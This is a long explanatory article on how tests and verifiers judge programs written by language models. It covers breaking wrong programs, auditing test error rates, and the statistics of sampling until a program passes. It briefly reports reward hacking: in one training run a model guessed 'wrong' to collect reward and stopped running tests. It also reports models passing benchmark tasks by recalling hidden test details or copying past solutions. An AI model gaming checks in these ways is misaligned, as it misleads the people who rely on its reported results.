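For debugging, the method adds two safeguards. The model predicts each output eight times, and the system uses the most frequent answer only if it gets enough votes. The system also writes several tests and accepts a change to the program only if the program then passes more of them. On 170 problems with subtle bugs, this procedure raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, by 12.9 points over debugging without tests and by 5.3 points over the same procedure with an untrained test writer.

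The correctness signal during training comes from solutions by people or stronger models, which are not available when the trained model faces a new task. A vote among the model's predicted outputs, like a vote among programs, can remove occasional errors but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

The 170 problems also don't show whether the method helps with tasks the model can't solve. The researchers collected wrong programs from several small models, so Qwen2.5 7B may have been able to solve some of the problems. The faulty programs also passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, and fixing such a program can be much easier than solving the task from scratch.

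#### Training on programs and tests together

CURE, a method from 2025, trains one model to write both programs and tests, without reference solutions. For each training problem, the model writes several of each, and the system runs every program on every test. Tests that come with the problem determine which programs are correct. The model then earns a reward for writing tests that correct programs pass and incorrect ones fail.

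Suppose the model writes three greedy programs and one correct program. A test that expects 0 for the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 accepts the correct program and rejects the other three, so it gets a high reward. A test that expects 4 accepts the three greedy programs and rejects the correct one, so it gets a penalty. The model can learn from these rewards that 0 is the better prediction, although nobody gave it the expected output for this list.

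This signal fails when the model never solves the task. If all four programs are greedy, the supplied tests can show that they are wrong, but a test that expects 0 and a test that expects 1 both reject all four, and there is no correct program to show which prediction is right. The same limit applies to any later method that judges a test only by running the model's own programs. With such methods, the model learns most about outputs on tasks it already solves occasionally, and any benefit on other tasks depends on whether the skill transfers.

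Training a model to predict expected outputs may also improve its predictions to some extent on tasks it cannot solve, because checking one small case can require less insight than finding a general method. Measuring this requires selecting tasks on which the model wrote no correct program before training, then comparing its expected outputs with those of a trusted solution. An increase in the average score is not sufficient evidence, since it could come entirely from tasks that the model could already solve some of the time.

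## Finding inputs that expose wrong programs

Valid inputs are easy to generate, but a wrong program may handle nearly all of them correctly, so the verifier needs to find one on which that program fails.

A single weight can determine whether the greedy method gives the right answer. Suppose the weights are 8, 7, 6, 5 and a fifth whole number. If the fifth is 1, the greedy program prints 1, which is right because the total is odd. Its answer is too large if the fifth weight is from 2 to 12, and right again from 13 upwards. A verifier who tries 1, 20 and 100 as small, medium and large weights will therefore see three correct answers.

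### The chance of missing an error

If a program fails on a share *f* of the inputs that a generator produces, the probability that *n* independent random tests all miss the error is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*fn*).

Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the verifier needs about 3/*f* tests for a 95% chance of catching the error.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
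|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | practically 0 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The share *f* depends on the generator as well as the program. Suppose a candidate stores the weights in a set, which keeps only one copy of each value. Given 5, 5, 3 and 3, it keeps only 5 and 3, so it prints 2 instead of 0. If the generator draws five weights between 1 and a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss the error. If it draws them between 1 and 10, at least 30% of the lists expose the error, and the chance that twenty tests all miss it is less than one in 1,000.

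*Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a programming contest. The task is to count the dates in a given period that read the same backwards, such as 20100102 for 2 January 2010. One wrong program gives February 28 days in every year. Its count is wrong only when the period includes 29 February 9220, because 92200229 is the only such date that ends in 0229. If a test generator picks two random days between the years 1000 and 9999 as the ends of the period, about 16% of the periods include that date. If it picks days only between 1900 and 2100, no period includes it, so the error goes undetected however many tests are run.

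Wrong programs differ widely in how often random inputs expose them. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 63 wrong programs that language models had written for recent Codeforces problems, all of which had passed the examples in the problem statements. One random input exposed 17.5% of the programs on average. Fifty inputs exposed 45.3%, and ten more added less than a percentage point. If each program had failed on 17.5% of random inputs, 50 inputs would have exposed practically all of them, so some programs evidently fail on many random inputs and others on almost none. The 45.3% is also low because the generator produced no usable inputs for some problems.

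Xie and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, write inputs for the same problems. The agent saw each problem statement and one correct solution, but not the wrong programs. Fifty of its inputs exposed 95.2% of the 63 wrong programs. The 63 include only programs that at least one of the compared methods exposed, so these percentages leave out any wrong programs that every method missed.

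Random inputs did better on older programs written by human contestants. Up to 50 random inputs per problem exposed 82.7% of the 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, while inputs from five coding agents exposed 92% to 93%. The five agents together also found errors that AtCoder's own tests had missed, with 906 of 20,375 accepted programs failing on some valid input.

### Breaking programs that random inputs miss

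*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that measures how well models find inputs that expose wrong programs. A model receives a problem statement and a wrong program, and must write a script that prints a valid input on which the program fails. The script has up to a minute to run. A validator checks that the input follows the problem statement, and the benchmark compares the wrong program's output with that of a correct solution, which the model normally doesn't see.

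The 324 problems come from Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. Sinha and colleagues removed easy problems, problems with several correct outputs, and programs whose only fault was being too slow. They gave priority to programs that had passed every official test before another contestant found an input that made them fail. They also asked a model to write a random input generator from each problem statement alone, ran it for up to a minute, and removed the 58 of 403 wrong programs that it exposed.

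Another 21 programs had deliberate traps that made them give a wrong output only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. Random testing would almost never find such a trap, but a reader of the code can see it immediately. Sinha and colleagues removed these programs too.

| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs broken | Broken when it also saw a correct solution | Broken when it could run code |
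|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The two strongest models could apparently solve nearly half of the problems, but they found failing inputs for fewer than one in ten of the wrong programs. Giving them the correct solution hardly helped, so not knowing the right method was only part of their difficulty.

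Sinha and colleagues also had models write a random input generator and a brute-force solution, then search for an input on which the brute-force solution and the wrong program gave different outputs. With this method, o3-mini broke 8.3% of the wrong programs, including many it had not broken before. On average, 35% of the searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the brute-force solution was wrong. Giving DeepSeek-V3 the correct solution to use instead raised its success rate from 4.0% to 15.1%.

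Sinha and colleagues conclude that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem. The results support this for the programs they selected, but the size of the gap is uncertain. They estimated the solving rates from ratings instead of measuring them. A model with rating *r* solves a problem with rating *p* with estimated probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*p* − *r*)/400)).

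o3-mini's rating is 2130, so the formula gives it a 50% chance on a problem rated 2130 and 9% on one rated 2530. The selection also favours programs that are hard to break. A verifier facing an ordinary wrong program should have an easier time.

### General and targeted generators

Cao and colleagues compared solving problems with breaking wrong programs more directly. They kept only the 208 problems that o1-mini had solved on its first attempt and gave models two tasks. The first was to write a general generator, which had to produce valid inputs with certain values at their maximum. Its inputs counted as valid if at least five correct programs agreed on every output. The second was to write a targeted generator, which had to produce a single input that made a given wrong program fail. Each wrong program had passed at least 60% of the official tests.

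The table shows the results for the 129 problems from a Chinese school competition. Six experienced contestants did the same tasks, with 15 minutes for each generator.

| Who wrote the generator | General generator valid at first try | Targeted generator worked at first try | Targeted generator worked within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 84.8% | 56.4% | 83.1% |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 62.7% | 83.9% |
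| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 52.6% | 91.6% |
| Human contestants | 96.1% | 90.1% | not measured |

o1-mini had solved every one of these problems but broke only 56% of the wrong programs at its first try. On the other 79 problems, which ask for standard algorithms, it broke 46%. This is a much smaller gap than in REFUTE, probably because the wrong programs were less subtle. Most models also did much better with ten tries, but a verifier can benefit from these only if it can tell which try succeeded.

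For 66 wrong programs, Cao and colleagues gave the models an explanation of the bug and instructions for triggering it. With this help, o3-mini's first try exposed the bug 83.2% of the time. Finding the bug is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but models can still fail to turn a known bug into a working input.

### How contestants break each other's programs

On Codeforces, contestants can earn points by "hacking" a rival's program, which means submitting an input on which it fails. They lose points if the attempt fails. *Codehacks*, by Hort and Moonen, collects records of 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 (39%) succeeded. Most attempts failed even though contestants choose their targets, presumably programs they suspect are wrong, and the penalty discourages guessing. About 15% of all attempts used an invalid input.

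About three quarters of the successful hacks caused a wrong answer, and more than a fifth made the program exceed its time limit. Over a quarter of the successful inputs were so long that Codeforces supplied only a shortened version, and Hort and Moonen left these out of their dataset. Many programs evidently fail only on large inputs, and comparison with a slow program cannot expose those failures.

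The success rate doesn't measure how hard it is to break a wrong program, because some of the targets may have been correct. The records also cover only programs that someone chose to attack.

### Results for models of 2026

Newer models find inputs that break far more programs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem statement and a program, but no correct solution. One collection has 1,046 programs that passed an online judge's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% of these, and the best model tested broke 77.0%. On wrong programs for the harder problems of a 2026 student olympiad, the same two models broke 87.6% and 92.0%, respectively.

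In REFUTE, models broke only about 4% of the programs that had passed every official test but that a person later broke. The comparison is rough because the programs come from different sites, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The best models can now break subtle programs, which Sinha and colleagues found models unable to do in early 2025.

It is less clear whether breaking a program is still harder than solving the problem, because Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the problems the leading models can solve. Failing to find an input that breaks a program is also still weak evidence that the program is correct. Opus 4.8 judged 24% of the 1,046 programs correct, although all 1,046 were wrong.

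Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across both collections, it broke 16.1% of the wrong programs without tools, 40.6% when it could run code, and 62.7% after training. An early version of the training rewarded only a correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by guessing "wrong", and it largely stopped running tests. On wrong programs, the final version gave three quarters of the reward for finding an input that broke the program. Checking those inputs required a correct solution for every training problem.

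### Choosing the inputs

| Kind of input | Example for the weights | What it may expose | What its author has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | A single weight; five weights of one billion | Unhandled special cases, numbers too large for their variable | The limits in the specification |
| Structured families | All weights equal; one weight heavier than the rest together | Mistakes with repeats or unusual proportions | The specification and common programming mistakes |
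| Stress inputs for speed | Sixty weights of about one billion each | An exhaustive search that doesn't finish, a table of sums that fills the memory | The largest permitted size, and which inputs are slow for the candidate's method |
| Inputs aimed at a suspected mistake | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | The greedy method | How the candidate works and where its reasoning fails |

Random inputs are a sensible first step. On another collection of wrong programs written by people, Xie and colleagues found that one random input exposed more programs on average than one input from a coding agent. But further random inputs soon began exposing the same programs again, and each later input from the agent exposed about six times as many new ones as a later random input. An input designed for one mistake may expose few programs, but often ones that other inputs miss.

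The first three kinds of input in the table require little or no understanding of the solution. The specification gives the limits, and a list of equal weights is worth trying on almost any program that splits weights. Stress inputs need more thought when a program is slow only on certain inputs. For example, the agent in *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many steps the candidate program would take in the worst case, then writes a program that generates the large input.

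To aim an input at a candidate program's weakness, the verifier has to understand how the program works. The greedy method always puts the two heaviest weights in different groups, because the second goes to the group that is still empty. A verifier who notices this can choose two heavy weights and three lighter ones with the same total, each lighter than either heavy weight. For example, 10 + 9 = 7 + 6 + 6, so the correct answer for these five weights is 0, but the greedy program prints 6. Any balanced split must keep the 10 and the 9 together, because no combination of 7, 6 and 6 adds up to 9. The same argument works for every list built this way, so the verifier can produce as many failing inputs as it wants, with their expected outputs, without knowing a fast method for the general task.

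Some mistakes are unrelated to the task. For example, a program may compare long texts by computing a short number, called a hash, from each and treating texts with equal hashes as identical. If there are a billion possible hashes, two random texts have the same hash about one time in a billion. But 40,000 random texts form about 800 million pairs, so a verifier who knows the formula and hashes 40,000 texts has a better than even chance of finding two different texts that the program treats as identical. Shi and colleagues use this method, among others.

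For mistakes in the main idea, they argue that finding a failing input is often no easier than solving the problem, because it takes a deep understanding of the program's assumptions. The greedy example is an exception, since one observation about the first two weights is enough. Diagnosing the mistake correctly usually matters. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 diagnoses by the model that Deng and colleagues had trained. The model's input broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or vacuous.

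A verifier that can't find the candidate's mistake can write several wrong programs and keep the inputs on which they fail. The agents in Xie and colleagues' study sometimes work this way. For the weights, the verifier might write the greedy program, the parity program and the one that drops repeats, then compare each with the slow program. The list 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 exposes the first two, and 5, 5, 3, 3 exposes the third. This helps only with mistakes the verifier can think of.

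## Measuring the errors of the tests and their effect on selection

A verifier can measure how often a test suite gives a wrong verdict by running the suite on programs already known to be right or wrong. Well-chosen inputs alone don't reveal this error rate.

This audit measures the share of correct programs that pass the tests and the share of wrong programs that fail them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first share the tests' "fidelity" and the second their "kill rate". Suppose the verifier has two correct programs for the weights, the slow one and the one that builds a table of sums, and three wrong ones: the greedy program, the parity program and the one that drops repeated weights.

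| Tests, with expected outputs | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 → 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 → 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 → 2 and 5, 5, 3, 3 → 0 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 → 1 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The last row has a perfect kill rate only because its expected output is wrong and none of the five programs prints 1. Liang and colleagues point out that a kill rate is uninformative without the fidelity, because a test with an arbitrary expected output can reject every program. Fidelity alone is also uninformative, since a suite with no tests accepts every correct program. Both measures are needed because a pass is evidence of correctness only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones.

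Five programs are too few for a reliable measurement. Even if a suite rejects all of 59 wrong programs, up to 5% of such programs might still pass it, at 95% confidence. The verifier should also measure the kill rate on programs that were not used to choose the tests. If it picked the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 because the greedy program fails on it, that failure doesn't show how well the test would catch other mistakes. Liang and colleagues therefore split each task's wrong programs into two halves, choose tests with one half, measure on the other, and then swap them.

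### Tests built from several human solutions

Programming contests suit such audits because online judges have already marked many programs right or wrong. He et al. used their test generator to build HardTests, a collection of 26,600 contest problems with tests. For each problem, they collected up to eight human-written solutions and ran them on all the generated inputs. If two solutions gave equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, their matching outputs became the expected outputs. The rule presumably allows some disagreement because generated inputs can be invalid, and correct programs may behave differently on those.

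To audit the tests, He and colleagues had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and took ten human submissions for each of 800 problems. They then compared the tests' verdicts on these programs with the official verdicts. For each difficulty level, the table gives precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Recall is the same as fidelity.

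| Author of the programs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95.2% / 98.0% | 95.0% / 98.3% | 70.8% / 75.4% | 55.9% / 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93.1% / 98.9% | 91.3% / 98.3% | 82.1% / 90.2% | 59.7% / 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% / 98.8% | 97.2% / 98.2% | 94.1% / 92.5% | 82.4% / 96.4% |
| People | 93.3% / 94.1% | 85.2% / 95.1% | 73.7% / 93.6% | 64.2% / 89.4% |

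Recall stays high at almost every level, but precision falls as the problems get harder. On the hardest problems, 44% of the 7B model's accepted programs were wrong, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's, although the same tests checked both models' programs. The 7B figure is rough. All of that model's recall figures at this level are multiples of 5%, which suggests that it wrote only about 20 correct programs for these problems.

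Other tests did much worse on the 7B model's programs for these problems. When He and colleagues kept only the inputs a model wrote directly, precision was 8.0%. Adding inputs from generator programs raised it to 47.7%, and adding inputs designed to break plausible wrong or slow programs raised it to 55.9%. Recall was 95% in all three cases, so the extra inputs rejected wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones. Tests built with the CodeContests method accepted every correct program, but nearly nine out of ten programs that passed were wrong.

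Better tests also helped when He and colleagues used them to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B, during training. After training with HardTests, the share of 105 new problems it solved within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8%. After training on the same problems with an older collection's tests, it rose only to 57.1%. With HardTests, the model's first-attempt success rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.4%.

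### The danger of trusting one accepted program

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when a test builder relies on a single accepted program instead of comparing several. They gave contest problems to two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, which could write up to three complete tests per reply. For each of the 114 problems in the main evaluation, they had three programs the contest site had accepted and 20 it had rejected.

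The first measurement was how often the models' own expected outputs were correct. On inputs for which the accepted programs all ran and agreed, Qwen2.5 predicted the agreed output 27.79% of the time and Qwen3.5 did so 50.12% of the time. By this standard, all the tests in a reply were right in only 2.53% of Qwen2.5's replies and 5.07% of Qwen3.5's.

Liang and colleagues then discarded the predictions and took the expected outputs from one accepted program. They compared the tests from a single reply with an "evolved" set, for which a program also made six small changes to the inputs. From each set, they kept up to three tests that together rejected the most wrong programs in one half, and measured the kill rate on the other half. Finally, they ran the remaining accepted programs on the selected tests and removed every test on which any of them failed or disagreed.

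| Problems | Model | Gain from evolution with one accepted program | Gain after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evaluation (114) | Qwen2.5 | 11.58 points | 2.12 points |
| Main evaluation (114) | Qwen3.5 | 12.57 points | 2.18 points |
| Development (142) | Qwen2.5 | 10.58 points | −0.02 points |
| Development (142) | Qwen3.5 | 13.38 points | −1.47 points |

Trusting one program thus created 9.46 to 14.85 points of apparent improvement. Most of this came from changes that made an input invalid. Suppose the task guarantees positive weights, but a change produces the list 3, −5. The slow Python program given earlier prints −2 for this list, because it starts with the total as its best difference so far. An equally correct program that starts with the first split it tries prints 2. The specification doesn't cover negative weights, so neither output is wrong. But a verifier that takes −2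 as the expected output will reject the second program, and may reject many wrong programs for the same bad reason.

Adding a second accepted program removed most of the false gain, leaving an apparent improvement of about 4 points. The audit also reversed the conclusion about which method was better, with asking the model three separate times beating evolution by 6.01 to 18.83 points. Both methods had the same maximum number of candidate tests.

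#### When accepted programs disagree

Accepted programs can also disagree on a valid input, for instance if one has a rare bug. Two doctoral students in software engineering therefore reviewed 300 of the 1,110 disputed inputs. Each worked alone from the problem statement and the input, without knowing what any program had printed. Liang and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all the disputed inputs, and estimate that both reviewers would call 94.41% of them invalid and 3.60% valid.

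The reviewers agreed that 18 inputs in the sample were valid. When they worked out the correct outputs themselves, their answer matched the first program's output in 13 cases and another accepted program's in one, while the other four remained unclear. Removing every disputed test therefore discards a few good ones. The loss may be greater when a model writes the inputs from scratch, where an estimated 27.91% of disputed inputs were valid, compared with 2.42% for evolved inputs. The 27.91% estimate comes from only 50 inputs. Liang and colleagues recommend settling disputes by returning to the problem statement, for example with a brute-force program on small inputs.

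#### A placebo for feedback

Liang and colleagues also gave the models two more rounds to improve their tests, telling them which wrong programs each earlier input had exposed. To check whether this information mattered, they created a placebo that kept the history and the number of detections but assigned the detections to inputs at random. With real feedback, the kill rate was 0.13 points higher than with the placebo for Qwen2.5 and 0.50 points lower for Qwen3.5.

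On another 138 problems, the differences were +1.99 and +0.28 points. The larger difference disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of usable inputs. They consider the question unresolved, partly because they designed the placebo after seeing the first results and relaxed a condition for including problems in the second set.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests written by people for real software have errors too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding models, contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and the benchmark runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. OpenAI had three experts review each task before releasing the benchmark in 2024.

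The review missed many flaws, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails before any test runs.
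- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description leaves out. In one case the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the tasks it didn't audit may include more.

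Running the tests on the developers' fix would not have revealed these flaws, because the developers wrote the tests to fit it. To measure fidelity, the verifier needs correct programs that people or models wrote from the specification alone. Tests for the weights could have the same problem. If they require a function named `smallest_difference` but the task statement gives no name, most correct programs will fail.

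Tests like these can favour a program whose author already knows the hidden details. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete solutions because they check too little.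 The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The best model had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed some with incomplete solutions and others by guessing or remembering what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

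### Why hard tasks are worse

The probability that an accepted program is correct depends on the tests and on *p*, the share of candidates that are correct. Let *a* be the share of correct candidates that pass the tests, and *b* the share of wrong candidates that pass. In the terms used above, *a* is the fidelity and 1 − *b* is the kill rate.

Out of all candidates, a share *pa* are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

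*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the tests accept a correct program with probability *a* = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability *b* = 0.05. If half of 10,000 candidates are correct, the tests accept 4,500 correct programs and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted programs are correct. If only 1% of the candidates are correct, the tests accept 90 of the 100 correct programs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted programs are correct. This share falls because far fewer of the candidates are correct, even though the tests' error rates are unchanged.

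The table gives the share of accepted programs that are correct when *a* is 0.9:

| Share of candidates that are correct | 5% of wrong programs pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

If no candidate is correct, every accepted program is wrong, however good the tests are. Accepting all the correct programs helps very little when *p* is small. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, raising *a* from 0.9 to 1 only increases the share of accepted programs that are correct from 15% to 17%. For that share to reach 95% with *a* = 0.9, the tests can accept only about one in 2,100 wrong programs. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take an audit of more than 6,000 wrong programs in which the tests reject every one.

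A similar pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. When a model needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that judged the solutions flagged far fewer as wrong, at most 24.4% even in the five-to-eight group.

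#### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

The value of *b* depends on which model wrote the programs as well as on the tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, using an extended set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Among the wrong programs, 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

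An earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), found that on the same benchmark, a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong. This seems to contradict Iyengar's result, but Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of wrong programs that are accepted.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass the tests, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

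Auditing the tests with one model's programs may therefore give misleading results for another model's programs. If a verifier measures *b* on a weak model's mistakes and then uses the tests on a stronger model's programs, it may underestimate how many wrong programs pass. Iyengar recommends measuring *b* again whenever the model changes.

### Sampling until something passes

A common way to solve a hard task is to have a model write programs until one passes the tests. More attempts raise the chance of writing a correct program, but a wrong program may pass first. Stroebl and colleagues showed that this limits the method no matter how many programs the model writes.

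Iyengar gives an exact formula. If *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is the share of candidates that pass, the probability of submitting a correct program after up to *N* independent attempts is

(*pa* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The second factor is the probability that some program passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it doesn't change with *N*. For *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

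| Programs written | At least one is correct | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 15% |

With a thousand programs, a correct one almost certainly exists, but the tests can't pick it out reliably.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this limit on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to accept programs and the extended tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. For several weak models, even an unlimited number of attempts would not have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate. These models are now old, but the limit applies to any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass the tests.

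They also found that false acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, not because the tests get worse. Suppose half of the tasks have *p* = 0.5 and the other half *p* = 0.01, with *a* and *b* as before. Then 86% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the easy tasks already have an accepted program, so only 19% of the newly accepted programs are correct.

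A verifier should therefore stop early if accepting a wrong program would do a lot of harm. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c*, and submitting nothing is worth 0. Accepting a program is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% when *c* = 4. At this value of *c*, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they tested this way. If *c* is large enough, it is best to make no attempts.

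Even perfect tests couldn't help with tasks that a model almost never solves. On 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% on average in a single attempt. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% within ten attempts. Iyengar calculates from its success rate on each problem that it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar describes a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of software issues in one attempt. Submitting only the fixes that a language model judged probably correct lowered the rate to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

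#### Adding a second check

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose two independent test suites each pass a correct program with probability *a* = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability *b* = 0.05. A correct program then passes both with probability 0.81, and a wrong one with probability 0.0025. If a fraction *p* = 0.01 of the candidate programs are correct, adding the second suite raises the share of accepted programs that are correct from 15% to 77%.

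In practice, the same wrong programs may pass both test suites. For example, if both contain only lists of four weights or fewer, the greedy program passes each one. Iyengar found a similar overlap among eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine votes instead of a single vote did not help there, but on science questions it raised the share of correct submissions by up to 4.8 points. A verifier that combines checks should therefore run the combination on programs already known to be right or wrong, because multiplying the separate error rates can greatly underestimate the combined error rate.

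### Auditing without a correct program

When nobody has solved a task, the verifier has no correct program to measure fidelity against. It can still use solved variants of the task, as Epoch AI does for its checkers, and audit part of the test suite directly.

The verifier can directly check the expected outputs of easier cases. Suppose a model has written 200 tests for the weights, and 120 of them have at most 20 weights. The slow program can compute the right answers for those 120. If 6 of those 120 expected outputs are wrong, the error rate is 5% on short lists and probably higher on the 80 long ones. The verifier can correct the 6, but any wrong outputs among the other 80 remain.

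Planted errors help to measure the kill rate. In mutation testing, a tester makes small changes to a program, such as replacing + with −, and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. Some changes don't affect any output, so accepting those versions is not an error. The verifier should therefore count a planted program as wrong only if it has proof, such as a better split than the one the program printed. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, which is a reason to include wrong programs that people or models wrote while trying to solve the task.

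Comparing the accepted programs' outputs on a new input can reveal false acceptances. Suppose ten programs pass the tests, and the verifier runs them on a new list of forty weights. Six print 12, three print 10 and one prints 14. At most one of these numbers is right, so at least four of the ten programs are wrong. If a program that prints 10 also supplies a split with that difference, the seven programs that print 12 or 14 are all wrong. This check gives a minimum number of false acceptances even though nobody knows the best difference for the list.

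Error rates from solved tasks are harder to carry over. The unsolved task may invite different mistakes, and even if *a* and *b* stay the same, *p* is probably much lower. The verifier can try to estimate *p* from the share *s* of candidates that pass, since the definition of *s* gives

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.05 and 6% of the candidates pass, then *p* is about 1.2%. This estimate is very sensitive to *b*. If 10 of 200 wrong programs in an audit passed the tests, the estimate of *b* would be 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.09. If *b* is actually 0.06, then *p* is 0 and every program that passed is wrong.
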